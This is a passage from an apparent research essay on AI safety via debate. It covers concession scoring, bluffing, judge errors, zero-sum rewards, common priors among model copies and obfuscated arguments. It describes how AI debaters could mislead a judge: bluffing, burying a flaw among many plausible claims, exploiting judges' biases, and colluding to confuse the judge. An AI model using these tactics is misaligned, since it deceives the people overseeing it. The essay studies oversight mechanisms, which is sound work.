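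Bob can gain by bluffing because the *c* that Alice loses when she concedes goes to him. If she still lost *c* but he received nothing, he would have no reason to challenge a claim he believed. But he would also have little reason to look for sound challenges, because he would gain nothing from one that she accepted at once.

Without any bluffing, Alice's credence after a challenge is 21% and defending costs her 0.59. Above that price, she never concedes. At *c* = 1, the winner-takes-all rule of the 2018 game, conceding never beats playing on. Alice is then 79% sure that she is wrong and argues on regardless. (A fee for continuing the debate would work the other way, since it has the same effect on her choice as subtracting the fee from *c*.)

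So even with a common prior and a much better-informed opponent, whether Alice concedes depends largely on the scoring rule the designer chooses. Her own reward would not show that anything had gone wrong. At *c* = 0.2, she expects −0.2 after a challenge whether she defends or concedes, but the judge has a chance to find out if the claim is true only if she defends it.

### A judge who makes mistakes

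Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict with probability *j*, whichever side is right. Alice's expected payoff from defending becomes

(2*j* − 1) × (2*p* − 1)

An unreliable judge pulls the payoff towards zero, because a debater with a bad case has some chance of winning. This has the same effect as dividing *c* by 2*j* − 1. If the judge is right 80% of the time (*j* = 0.8), a *c* of 0.2 has the same effect as 0.33 would with a perfect judge. Bob bluffs 11% of the time instead of 18%, Alice concedes to 59% of challenges instead of 73%, and the value of *c* above which she never concedes falls from 0.59 to 0.35. If the judge is right less than about 67% of the time, she won't concede even when *c* is 0.2.

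Random errors therefore make a debater more stubborn. Errors that favour one side are different, and human judges make them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that techniques such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

A debater who expects a slanted verdict may have reason to concede a claim it knows is true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a class of questions on which the verdict can be slanted even when the judge reasons correctly from each fact. The debaters reveal one fact per turn, and the judge will hear only a limited number of turns. Suppose Alice correctly claims that six conditions all hold, each condition had a 50% chance of holding beforehand, and each debater gets three turns. Alice demonstrates three of the conditions, while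 Bob spends his turns on irrelevant facts. Three conditions remain unverified, so the judge gives Alice's claim a probability of 1/8.

In that game, each debater's score depends on how much closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than their opponent's is. Alice's score is 1/8 − 7/8, or −0.75. If conceding would lose her less than 0.75, she should concede, even though she is certain of the claim and Bob knows nothing that she doesn't. She could have proved the claim if they had each had six turns.

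Bob can also use up Alice's turns. In another example from the same paper, he points out an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. Before anyone mentions them, the problem and the fix cancel out in the judge's expectations. Once Bob reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero until Alice spends a turn on the fix, and with enough such problems she runs out of time. One check for this failure, suggested in the paper, is to reverse the speaking order. If that changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

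### Assigned sides and chosen sides

When sides are assigned, Alice learns nothing from the mere fact that Bob opposes her. At 70% confidence, she expects to gain 0.4 by defending, so she would not concede however small the penalty for conceding. But what an assigned opponent manages to produce can still be evidence for her and the judge.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) works out how a judge can use this. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 rises, 32 point one way and 8 the other, but the politician has no time to examine them all and doesn't know which way the majority points. Two economists argue for opposite answers, and each must submit four examples that stand up to checking. Both can find four, so doing so doesn't show which economist is right.

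The politician can learn more by making an arbitrary demand that is easier to meet with a larger stock of examples. For instance, the politician can announce a random ranking in advance and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked entry. If each economist submits a single example, the one with the weaker case wins only when the top-ranked of the 40 examples is one of that economist's 8, which is 20% of the time. If the ranking covers sets of four, the stronger side can choose from 35,960 sets and the weaker side from 70, so the error rate is about 0.2%. Neither economist needs to know what the other has. If they do know, Heckett and Conitzer show that another kind of rule can make the error fall much faster as the imbalance between the sides grows. Both economists persist to the end in every version, so the politician can't tell who is right from their persistence.

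Letting debaters choose their sides would make a challenge informative if they chose according to what they believed, but language models often don't. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the models tended to pick the side that suited the description of the judge. In the sequential debates, one model chose first and the other automatically got the opposite side, so the second model's opposition carried no information. The second model still had a significant advantage, since it could answer each argument and had the last word. Alice could draw the wrong conclusion from either model, because the first one's choice would mainly reflect the judge and the second one's success would partly reflect the order of speaking.

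Debaters who can choose their answers can also give in before the debate begins. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a game in which the debaters all know the right answer and announce their answers one after another. They argue only if the answers differ. If everyone agrees, the human has to accept that answer, and a randomly chosen debater wins. With two debaters, agreeing gives each a half chance of the prize, which is midway between winning and losing, like a concession at *c* = 0.

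When a question has two possible answers and the debate is long enough to overcome the human's initial leanings, both debaters announce whichever answer is slightly easier to argue for, even if each would slightly prefer the human to believe the other. The second debater joins the first because it expects to lose otherwise, so it can abandon the truth while remaining just as confident in it. The human sees two expert systems agree, whether their answer is true or false. With an odd number of debaters, ties don't arise, so ease of arguing can't break them. Sornwanee finds that the debaters' slight preference for or against the human being right decides the answer instead.

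### Demski's scoring: +1, 0 and −2

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed giving debaters +1 for a convincing refutation, 0 for conceding or for an unconvincing reply, and −2 for being refuted. Points accumulate across turns, so a debater who keeps lying can keep losing them.

In his example, someone has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gets 1 point and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second AI concedes. Each has gained 1 and lost 2, so both finish on −1. The first AI won the argument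 but scored lower than it would have if nobody had objected.

To see when a reply is worth making, let *s* be the probability that it convinces the judge and *r* the probability that the opponent then refutes it. The expected score is

*s* × 1 − *r* × 2

which is better than the 0 for conceding only if *s* is more than twice *r*. This is Demski's 2:1 condition. If only a convincing reply can cost its author the 2 points, the condition means that the opponent must have less than an even chance of refuting a reply that has convinced the judge.

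The penalty has to exceed 1 because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. Suppose Alice has no honest reply left but can think of a convincing lie, and that Bob will certainly expose it if he gets another turn. If the debate stops before then with probability *e*, a penalty of 1 gives her

1 − (1 − *e*) = *e*

That is above zero, so lying beats conceding however unlikely she is to get away with it. With a penalty of 2, the lie is worth 2*e* − 1, which is negative if the debate is more likely than not to continue. Any penalty above 1/(1 − *e*) makes lying worse than conceding. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, that threshold is about 1.11, so a penalty of 2 is well above it.

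In the game with two signals, suppose that a reply defending a true claim convinces the judge for good, while a reply defending a false one convinces the judge for only one turn. Alice expects *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2), or 2*p* − 1, from replying. Conceding gives her 0, so she faces the same choice as at *c* = 0. She concedes when *p* is 21% and replies when it is 70%.

Bob, by contrast, gains a point as soon as his challenge convinces the judge, and he keeps it if Alice concedes. When every challenge is convincing at first, in equilibrium Bob bluffs a third of the time and Alice, with a "true" signal, concedes to about 22% of challenges. Half of the claims she concedes this way are true. Demski's scoring removes Alice's reason to defend a hopeless claim, but it rewards Bob for making a challenge that she may not contest.

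Even modest distrust can cause the early resignations that Demski worried about. In the two-signal game, Alice should resign if she is 70% sure of her claim and Bob could defeat a sound reply with a convincing falsehood more than about 29% of the time. Early resignations also happen when debate is working, because two honest debaters have nothing left to argue about once one of them has given a good answer. A developer who saw only short debates therefore couldn't tell whether the debaters were honest or just distrusted each other.

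### Kovařík, Shah and the case for zero-sum rewards

Demski's scoring isn't zero-sum, because a successful refutation adds one point and removes two. Vojta Kovařík, who wrote *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with Ryan Carey, had argued that any departure from zero-sum rewards was likely to break debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* reproduces his main example, in which a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% and create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if the designers make both sides lose when the judge is confused.

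The figures are consistent if the 5 points apply to debates in which the judge isn't confused. A debater that started with an even chance would then win 55% of the remaining 90%, or 49.5% of all debates. If confusion counts as a draw, mentioning the flaw raises the debater's average payoff from 0 to 0.09. If confusion counts as a loss for both sides, mentioning it lowers the payoff to −0.01, so the debater stays silent about a fatal flaw. But a debater whose chance of winning started below 45% would mention the flaw under either rule.

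Kovařík concluded more broadly that once the total reward can vary, debaters have to weigh exposing each other's flaws against keeping that total high. Demski accepted the example but thought it was mostly an argument against penalties for confusion. He agreed that the broader worry applied to his own game if convincing false refutations were always available. Each debater could then gain 1 by making the other lose 2, turn after turn, and both would be better off with a truce. When a commenter asked whether debaters might collude in this way, he answered that training was less like a negotiation than the concern implied. If training rewards each move only for its immediate result, debaters will learn to attack whenever doing so increases their immediate reward.

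Kovařík's argument doesn't require a large penalty for conceding. The game with two signals is zero-sum at every value of *c*, since Bob gains whatever Alice loses, but depending on *c*, Alice can have a strong reason to concede or none at all. A designer can therefore keep the game zero-sum and still let a debater concede for a modest penalty. Later theory has generally kept zero-sum payoffs, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025).

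The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more damaging objection in the comments on Demski's essay. Demski had argued that under zero-sum scoring, a beaten debater would never stop answering honest points with new plausible falsehoods. The result would then depend on who happened to speak last, which gives a liar an even chance instead of certain defeat. Shah replied that this assumes every argument, honest or not, has a convincing answer. If so, the judge can't tell honesty from dishonesty by the debaters' moves, and no scoring based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. If false answers eventually run out, an honest debater gets the last word in a long enough debate, and zero-sum scoring works.

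Shah also pointed out that the −2 could make the honest debater concede. If the first debater lies, the second may have an honest refutation but expect the first to answer it with another lie that the judge will believe, and so concede. Demski called this "really bad" and accepted that his scoring requires the chance of a successful dishonest refutation to be below 50% in every case. He admitted that the advantage he had claimed for his scoring needed "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall".

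He kept a weaker position, that convincing lies might always exist but be harder to find than honest answers. Training could then settle on honesty before the debaters learned to lie well. But the same effect would stop a liar from arguing for ever under zero-sum scoring, so it is no reason to prefer the −2. The proposal's remaining advantage is that it treats concession as an ordinary outcome rather than a defeat. A zero-sum game with a low *c* does that too, though it also invites bluffing.

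### When zero-sum debates reveal the truth

Debaters with opposed interests don't necessarily leave the judge informed. In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024), the outcome depends on what the second speaker can do to the first speaker's evidence.

Their model has an accuser and a respondent who compete for public support. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the higher the public's estimate of it, the more people side with the accuser. Each party chooses in advance how it will inform the public, for instance by deciding which experts to invite, and can't change that plan once the facts come in. The accuser goes first. The respondent can then only add information to what the accuser has revealed if the debate is "constructive", and can only blur it if the debate is "toxic".

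When the parties' interests are zero-sum, the constructive debate reveals the whole truth and the toxic one reveals nothing. Suppose that hiding some of the truth in a constructive debate helped the accuser. It would hurt the respondent by the same amount, and the respondent could reveal the rest. The accuser can do the same if secrecy helps the respondent. Neither can do better than under full disclosure, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. In a toxic debate, each party can keep the public from learning anything, so whichever party disclosure would hurt can prevent it, and revealing nothing is an equilibrium. Both results hold whatever the public believed beforehand, and under further conditions on preferences these are the only equilibria.

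The model also shows that when the parties' interests are not fully opposed, both can gain by agreeing to keep details from the public, which is the kind of shared interest that worried Kovařík. In one example, each extra supporter is worth more to a party the more supporters it already has. Each party's expected payoff is 1/2 if they reveal only whether the truth lies above or below one half, but 5/12 if they reveal it exactly. With zero-sum payoffs, no such agreement could benefit both parties, because one's gain would be the other's loss.

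The results depend on the parties being able to withhold or blur information but not lie, so that their messages carry real evidence. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) finds that a zero-sum debate leaves the judge no better off when debaters can say anything without penalty and nobody can check their claims. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium: the debaters say whatever helps them, so the judge can do just as well by ignoring them.

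Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also assume that the parties know no more than the public when they choose their strategies. They expect their results to hold even if the parties have private information, because anything the first party reveals by its choice helps the second, so the first can't gain by signalling. They compare this reasoning to the no-trade theorem. But parties in their model carry out their strategies whatever happens, whereas Alice decides whether to continue after Bob has challenged her. If his challenge persuades her to concede a true claim before presenting evidence she would otherwise have given, the guarantee of full disclosure no longer applies to the debate.

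## Two copies of one model: do AI debaters share a prior?

In the game with two signals, Alice and Bob began with exactly the same probabilities. Two people rarely would, but two AI debaters might, because in the self-play that Irving and colleagues proposed, one network argues both sides and learns from the results. Alice and Bob then have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds to any text.

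### What copies have in common

In Aumann's model, a prior is a probability distribution over every way the world might be. A language model doesn't contain such a distribution. It assigns probabilities to what text comes next, and an experimenter who wants its prior for a claim has to ask the model for it. The answer may depend on how the question is worded. Training also doesn't guarantee that its answers to related questions are consistent, so a model might give a claim a probability of 70% and its denial 40%.

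The closest thing the two copies have to a common prior is how they would respond before their inputs differ. Given the same text, they assign the same probabilities to what comes next. They can still write different things because they usually pick words at random according to those probabilities. This is probably why copies of GPT-4o disagreed about exam questions in the experiment by Hao and colleagues.

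Alice is told to defend the claim and Bob to attack it, so the two copies have different inputs from the start. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing about the claim from being assigned a side. But the instruction is part of a network's input text, and it may shift every later answer, including the probability the network gives the claim. The two copies could then behave as if they had different priors, even though neither has seen any evidence.

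Bob could come to know more than Alice in several ways, and not all of them leave a common prior in place:

- *Private documents.* Bob reads a file that Alice can't see. In Aumann's terms his cells are smaller than they were, and the prior is still common.
- *Tools.* Bob runs a program or a search. This works like a private document, though the judge may find the result harder to check.
- *More computation.* Bob thinks for longer about facts that both of them have. Aumann's model has no room for this, because everyone in it already knows all the consequences of what they know.
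- *A different model.* Bob's network may have learned more in training, but it may also start from different assumptions, and Alice can't easily tell which of these explains a disagreement.

Copies also need to know that they are copies. Lederman points out that the usual case for common priors shows at most that rational people have the same prior, not that they have common knowledge of which prior it is. If nobody tells Alice that her opponent runs on the same weights, she shares his prior but can't use that fact in her reasoning.

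### Should rational agents share a prior?

The Harsanyi doctrine holds that only a difference in information can justify a difference in probabilities. Aumann defended it in a 1987 paper on games by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He argued that it makes no sense to ask an expert what you should like, but people do ask experts for probabilities, and they criticise wishful thinking as a mistake. He saw no rational basis for disagreement among people "who have always been fed precisely the same information". Two copies of one network fit that description better than any two people do.

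Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let preferences differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each individual. A common answer, which Hellman reports in *Almost Common Priors*, is that if priors can differ, a theorist can explain any outcome by choosing suitable ones. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds this unconvincing because a theorist who can choose people's preferences has just as much freedom.

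Morris also argued from experience. If people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman replied that scientists who have argued for decades might share a prior without having common knowledge of it. The exchange doesn't settle much about copies of one model, because Morris had in mind disagreements between people with different histories.

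Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned what a prior refers to. If it describes beliefs that people really held before their private information arrived, nothing about rationality requires those beliefs to have been the same. If it is only a device for writing down what people believe now, about the world and about each other's beliefs, then the earlier stage never existed, and it is unclear what sharing a prior would mean. Aumann answered that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. If people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin rightly objects that the first of these conditions already assumes what Aumann wanted to defend.

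For copies, however, the earlier stage is real, because they were identical before they received different instructions and documents. An experimenter can restore that stage by running the model again without those instructions and documents.

The common prior assumption can also have meaning without an earlier stage, and *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) characterises versions of it for that case. Betting offers a practical test, because agents without a common prior would knowingly accept some bet against each other. An experimenter could show two copies the same evidence, instruct them to take opposite sides, and offer them bets on the claim. If both knowingly accepted a bet from which each expected to gain, their instructions would have made their beliefs differ.

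Hédoin's further objection applies to claims about what people will do. Even if some rule picks out the rational prior in every situation, it helps Alice predict Bob only if she thinks he follows it too, and Bayes' rule doesn't imply that he does. Some theorists answer that people get this belief from a common culture. Copies of one model could get it from their shared training, provided that each knows about it.

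### The origin of different priors

If Bob runs on a different model, it is no longer natural to assume that he and Alice share a prior, and Alice has to decide what to make of the difference. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that she can't simply accept the difference and keep her own prior. In his example, two astronomers have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they attribute their disagreement to different priors.

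Standard models can't describe an agent who wonders where its prior came from, because every prior in them is common knowledge from the start. Hanson adds *pre-priors*, the probabilities an agent would consider reasonable before learning which priors everyone has received. He then requires that an agent who updates its pre-prior on the actual assignment of priors end up with the prior it has, a condition he calls *pre-rationality*.

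Suppose a company trains two networks in the same way but from different random numbers. One comes out giving a claim a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and a coin toss decides which of them is Alice. If *q* is Alice's pre-prior, pre-rationality requires

*q*(claim | Alice has 80%, Bob has 20%) = 80%

*q*(claim | Alice has 20%, Bob has 80%) = 20%

But a coin toss has no connection with the claim, so both lines should give the same number. Alice can't accept this and also keep her prior. If she thinks the two assignments were equally likely, she has to believe that the coin was four times as likely to give her the higher prior if the claim is true as if it is false. Bob has to believe the reverse. So they disagree about the coin as well as the claim, and at least one of them believes something about the coin that no ordinary account of coin tosses supports.

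Bayes' rule doesn't require an agent to be pre-rational, so a stubborn Alice could reject the condition without contradicting herself. The argument is also weaker when the two networks differ for a reason. If Bob's training included far more medical text, his different starting point on a medical claim reflects information, and Alice should move towards him. A difference that comes only from the random numbers gives her no reason to prefer either starting point.

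### All the evidence shared, and still no agreement

Two Bayesians with different priors can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Suppose an auditor has approved a piece of software, and Alice and Bob are debating whether it is safe. They agree that approved software is 90% likely to be safe if the auditor is reliable and 30% likely if not. But Alice starts out 80% sure that the auditor is reliable, and Bob only 20%. Both then learn that the auditor found a fault planted as a test. They agree that a reliable auditor is twice as likely to find it as an unreliable one.

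| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor is reliable, before the test | 80% | 20% |
| Auditor is reliable, after the test | 89% | 33% |
| Software is safe, before the test | 78% | 42% |
| Software is safe, after the test | 83% | 50% |

The test doubles both sets of odds, from 4:1 to 8:1 for Alice and from 1:4 to 1:2 for Bob. They are still 33 percentage points apart about the software, and neither has anything left to tell the other. Five successes would bring Alice to 90% and Bob to 83%, but a short debate may not supply that much evidence.

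The example takes its structure from *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), which argues that reducing disagreement about a background belief, here the auditor's reliability, reduces disagreement about the claim. The paper describes the reduction as proportional, which is only roughly right. If Bob had started at 50% on the auditor, the gap between the debaters' priors would have been half as large, but the final gap about the software would have fallen by 60%, to 13 points.

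Different priors also change what Alice should learn from Bob's opinion. Suppose only Bob saw the test, and he tells her only that he gives the auditor a 33% chance of being reliable. If she knows that he started at 20%, she can work out that the test doubled his odds, and she should rise from 80% to 89%. If she wrongly assumes that he started at 80%, as she did, she will infer strong evidence against the auditor and fall to 33%. So a debater who mistakes a different model for a copy of itself could concede a claim because of evidence that supports it.

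Freeborn and colleagues think some concessions help people agree. They studied 3,051 posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Of the strategies they coded, conceding a point had the strongest positive association with a change of mind, while direct challenges had a negative one. A language model did the coding with limited human checks, and politeness or the length of the replies might explain the pattern. The concessions they recommend concern background beliefs, so Bob could grant that the auditor has a good record and still dispute whether the software is safe.

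### Almost common knowledge

Debaters with the same prior may still lack common knowledge of each other's probabilities, for instance because one might have misread a message. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet worked out how much disagreement this allows. They replaced knowledge with belief that has a probability of at least *p*. An event is *evident p-belief* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*. Two people's posteriors are *common p-belief* if some evident p-belief event has happened and, whenever that event happens, each person gives a probability of at least *p* to their having those posteriors.

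Monderer and Samet proved that, under a common prior, posteriors that are common *p*-belief can differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the limit to 1 − *p* and showed that it can't be lower.

His example is easy to check with *p* = 0.9. There are three states, with probabilities of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Alice's cells are {1,2} and {3}, Bob's are {1} and {2,3}, the event is {1,2}, and the true state is 2. Alice is certain of the event. Bob gives it

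(9/11) ÷ (10/11) = 90%

Each of them also gives state 2 a probability of 90%, and state 2 is the only state in which they hold these posteriors. The posteriors are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, which equals 1 − *p*. Monderer and Samet's limit on this gap is 0.2.

The proof resembles Aumann's. Take an evident event of the kind the definition requires, and consider the states in which Alice is at least *p* sure of it. In at least a fraction *p* of these, weighted by probability, Bob is at least *p* sure of it too. Let *m* be the probability of the disputed event in the states where both are that sure. Alice's posterior is an average that gives *m* a weight of at least *p*, so it lies between *pm* and *pm* + (1 − *p*). Bob's posterior lies in the same interval, so the two differ by at most 1 − *p*.

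Debaters will often state a range rather than an exact figure. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) cover that case in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. They take a set of states and measure how far each person falls short of knowing whether the true state is in it, and how much of the set lies outside the event in question. If both errors are small and the stated ranges are narrow, the posteriors must be close together. Their results also apply to people who pass their posteriors back and forth over a noisy channel.

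These limits apply to beliefs, but similar beliefs can lead to opposite moves. At *c* = 0.2, Alice should concede if her credence is 39% and defend if it is 41%. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a more extreme case, the electronic mail game, in which people come very close to common knowledge and still act as if they had none.

Alice and Bob each choose A or B. On ordinary days, each gains 1 if both choose A. On special days, which are less common, each gains 1 if both choose B. Anyone who chooses B alone loses 2, and in every other case a player gets 0. Only Alice can see what kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer automatically sends Bob's a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

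Suppose Alice chooses A on ordinary days. If Bob receives no message, the day is almost certainly ordinary, so he chooses A as well. Now suppose that the day is special and Alice gets no confirmation. Either her message went astray or Bob's reply did, and the chance that hers did is slightly higher, at 50.25%. In that case Bob will choose A. The most she can expect from choosing B is

0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 = −0.51

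so she chooses A too. Bob reasons in the same way if he gets one message and then nothing, as does Alice if she gets one confirmation and then nothing. However many messages arrive, both choose A and miss the gain from choosing B together.

After ten confirmations, each knows that the other knows, through many levels, that the day is special. But that fact is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more, because whoever is waiting for a reply always thinks their own last message probably failed. Many levels of such knowledge are therefore a poor substitute for Monderer and Samet's condition.

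Debaters who write in one shared transcript avoid much of this problem, since each can see that the other has the same text. The problem can return for anything outside the transcript, such as whether Bob has opened a file that Alice sent him. Rubinstein's game rewards coordination, so it is less relevant to zero-sum debates than to scoring like Demski's, where both debaters can sometimes do better by stopping together.

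### Deals between opponents

Suppose Bob hates Alice, and there is a sweet on the table. Alice thinks it is chocolate and Bob thinks it is poison, so both want her to eat it. Their goals are completely opposed, but they cooperate because they expect different things to happen when she eats it.

Two debaters could do the same and leave the judge worse off. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and each has an even chance if they argue clearly. They could instead fill their turns with technical detail that the judge can't follow. If Alice and Bob each believe they would win 70% of the time with a confused judge, each now expects 0.4 instead of zero. Neither has a reason to object, even though the judge learns nothing.

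Zero-sum rewards don't prevent this. One debater's gain is the other's loss in every outcome, but each debater works out an expected gain from their own probabilities. If Alice gives herself a probability *a* of winning and Bob gives her a probability *b*, their expected payoffs add up to

(2*a* − 1) + (1 − 2*b*) = 2(*a* − *b*)

With a common prior and the same information, *a* and *b* are equal and the total is zero, so if one debater expects to gain from a deal, the other expects to lose. Private information doesn't make a deal attractive to both, because by the no-trade theorem it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain. Near-copies are also fairly safe, because the total is at most 0.1 if their estimates differ by no more than five percentage points.

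Kovařík's case for zero-sum rewards therefore depends on the debaters' beliefs as well as their payoffs. Training offers some further protection, since two debaters can't both win 70% of the same debates, and repeated losses should correct whichever is wrong. Training would help less with a deal that depends on a rare event, or on a fact that nobody will check for years. Copies could also lose their protection if being told to defend a side makes each overconfident about persuading the judge.

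### When copies agree

A drawback of using copies is that they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right about 94% of the time. If the second copy reproduces the first's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, the figure falls to 86%. If it does so 90% of the time, the figure is 81%, only slightly above the 80% from asking one copy.

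Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that this is a general problem with asking a model to check itself. Each new attempt draws on nearly the same probabilities as the last, so agreement may reflect what was familiar from training rather than what is true. They don't measure how large this effect is. They also think that giving a model an adversarial role can bring out coherent answers it would rarely produce otherwise. That is a reason to assign sides even when two copies would give the same answer, although assigning sides may itself make their priors differ.

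Alice should therefore gain little confidence from a copy that agrees with her. A copy that disputes her claim by choice deserves more attention. If copies seldom disagree when they have the same facts, Bob's challenge probably comes from something he has seen or worked out that she hasn't. A challenge from a different model might only reflect a different prior.

A designer who wants the debaters to catch each other's mistakes might still prefer two different models, even though they would have more disagreements that evidence can't resolve and more opportunities for side deals. Giving copies of one model different documents would vary what they know while keeping their prior common, but both copies would still share any error that training had put into the weights.

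## An argument neither side can check: debaters with limited computation

The people in Aumann's model know every mathematical truth from the start, because a mathematical truth holds in every state. If the question were whether some 600-digit number is prime, Alice and Bob would both give the right answer a probability of 1 and have nothing to debate. Real debaters can know all the relevant facts and still not know what follows from them.

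Limited computation might let two debaters go on disagreeing where the agreement theorem rules it out, which would weaken the case for conceding to a better-informed opponent. But it gives an honest debater a new reason to concede, because she may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who led the work behind *Debate update* (2020), illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. No published method can find those primes in a reasonable time. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers did not break the encryption standard based on numbers of this size, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research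 Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

The debaters have to say whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. Alice is honest and says it does. She runs a test that can recognise a composite number without finding its factors. Her proof that the test is reliable has two steps. The first shows that a certain lemma is true, and the second shows that if the lemma is true, the test is never wrong about composites.

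Bob says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. He picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Alice knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she is supposed to be unable to tell which. If she could always tell, she could repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges until she had factored RSA-2048.

Alice can easily answer Bob's split as stated, because one of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it. If X is above the root, his first claim must be false, and if X is below it, his second must be. Bob can repair the argument by splitting only the numbers up to the square root. That range contains exactly one of the primes, so exactly one of his claims is false, and he can choose X so that Alice thinks each is equally likely to be the false one.

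The debate then moves to one of the two claims, and Bob splits that range in the same way. After about a thousand splits, a single number is left, and the judge can test it by division. This exposes Bob only if the debate has followed the false claim at every split. If Alice has to guess, her chance of choosing the false claim every time is around 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues has the same structure, but its honest side always knew which half to attack because it had unlimited computing power.

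Bob can make the same complaint about Alice's proof, insisting that it contains a mistake he can't locate. The judge then sees two arguments, and each debater says the other's has an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Alice's argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in Bob's.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate. Searching for errors in a proof that a primality test works is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice could therefore persuade the judge that Bob's failure to find a mistake in her proof is evidence that it is correct, while her failure to find one in his argument is not evidence for his. Barnes made much the same point when Filan interviewed her for the podcast AXRP. The harder cases are dishonest arguments that look more like honest ones.

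### Four claims, one of them false

Their construction in formal logic has no such giveaway. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose F is false and Bob wants to prove it. He picks a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A implies F

Together they prove F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it is claim 1, and if A is true, it is claim 2. To support each claim, Bob splits it again with the help of two more propositions, B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true:

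- 1.1: B implies A
- 1.2: (B implies A) implies A
- 2.1: C implies (A implies F)
- 2.2: (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

| If A is | and | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
| false | B is false | 1.2 |
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 25%. So Alice should think each of the four claims is 75% likely to be true, even though she is certain that at least one of them is false.

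Bob can keep splitting until, after ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims. A calibrated Alice gives each one a probability of 99.9% while knowing that what they jointly prove is false. Her beliefs are consistent, like those of someone who thinks each ticket in a lottery will probably lose but knows that one will win. But a judge could easily go wrong, either by treating the claims as independent and multiplying their probabilities, which would give F about a 37% chance of being true, or by looking at a single claim and seeing Alice admit that it is almost certainly correct.

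Bob needs propositions that Alice can't settle, because if she found out whether A was true, she would know which half of the argument contained the flaw. He doesn't have to be able to settle them himself or be better informed than Alice. In Barnes and Christiano's description of the method outside formal logic, Bob picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and help his case if the judge accepts it. He argues for it and then repeats the process. Eventually he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

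### Conceding without losing confidence

In the game with two signals, Alice conceded because Bob's challenge made her doubt her claim. Against an obfuscated argument, she can stay 100% confident in her claim while her chance of winning falls.

Suppose the debate narrows to a single claim, on which the judge rules correctly, and Alice must choose at random where to look for the flaw. After *d* splits, her chance of winning is 1 in 2^*d*. As before, she does better to concede when it is below (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the penalty for conceding.

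| *c* | Alice concedes if her chance of winning is below | Splits Bob needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 8 |
| 1 | 0% | she never concedes |

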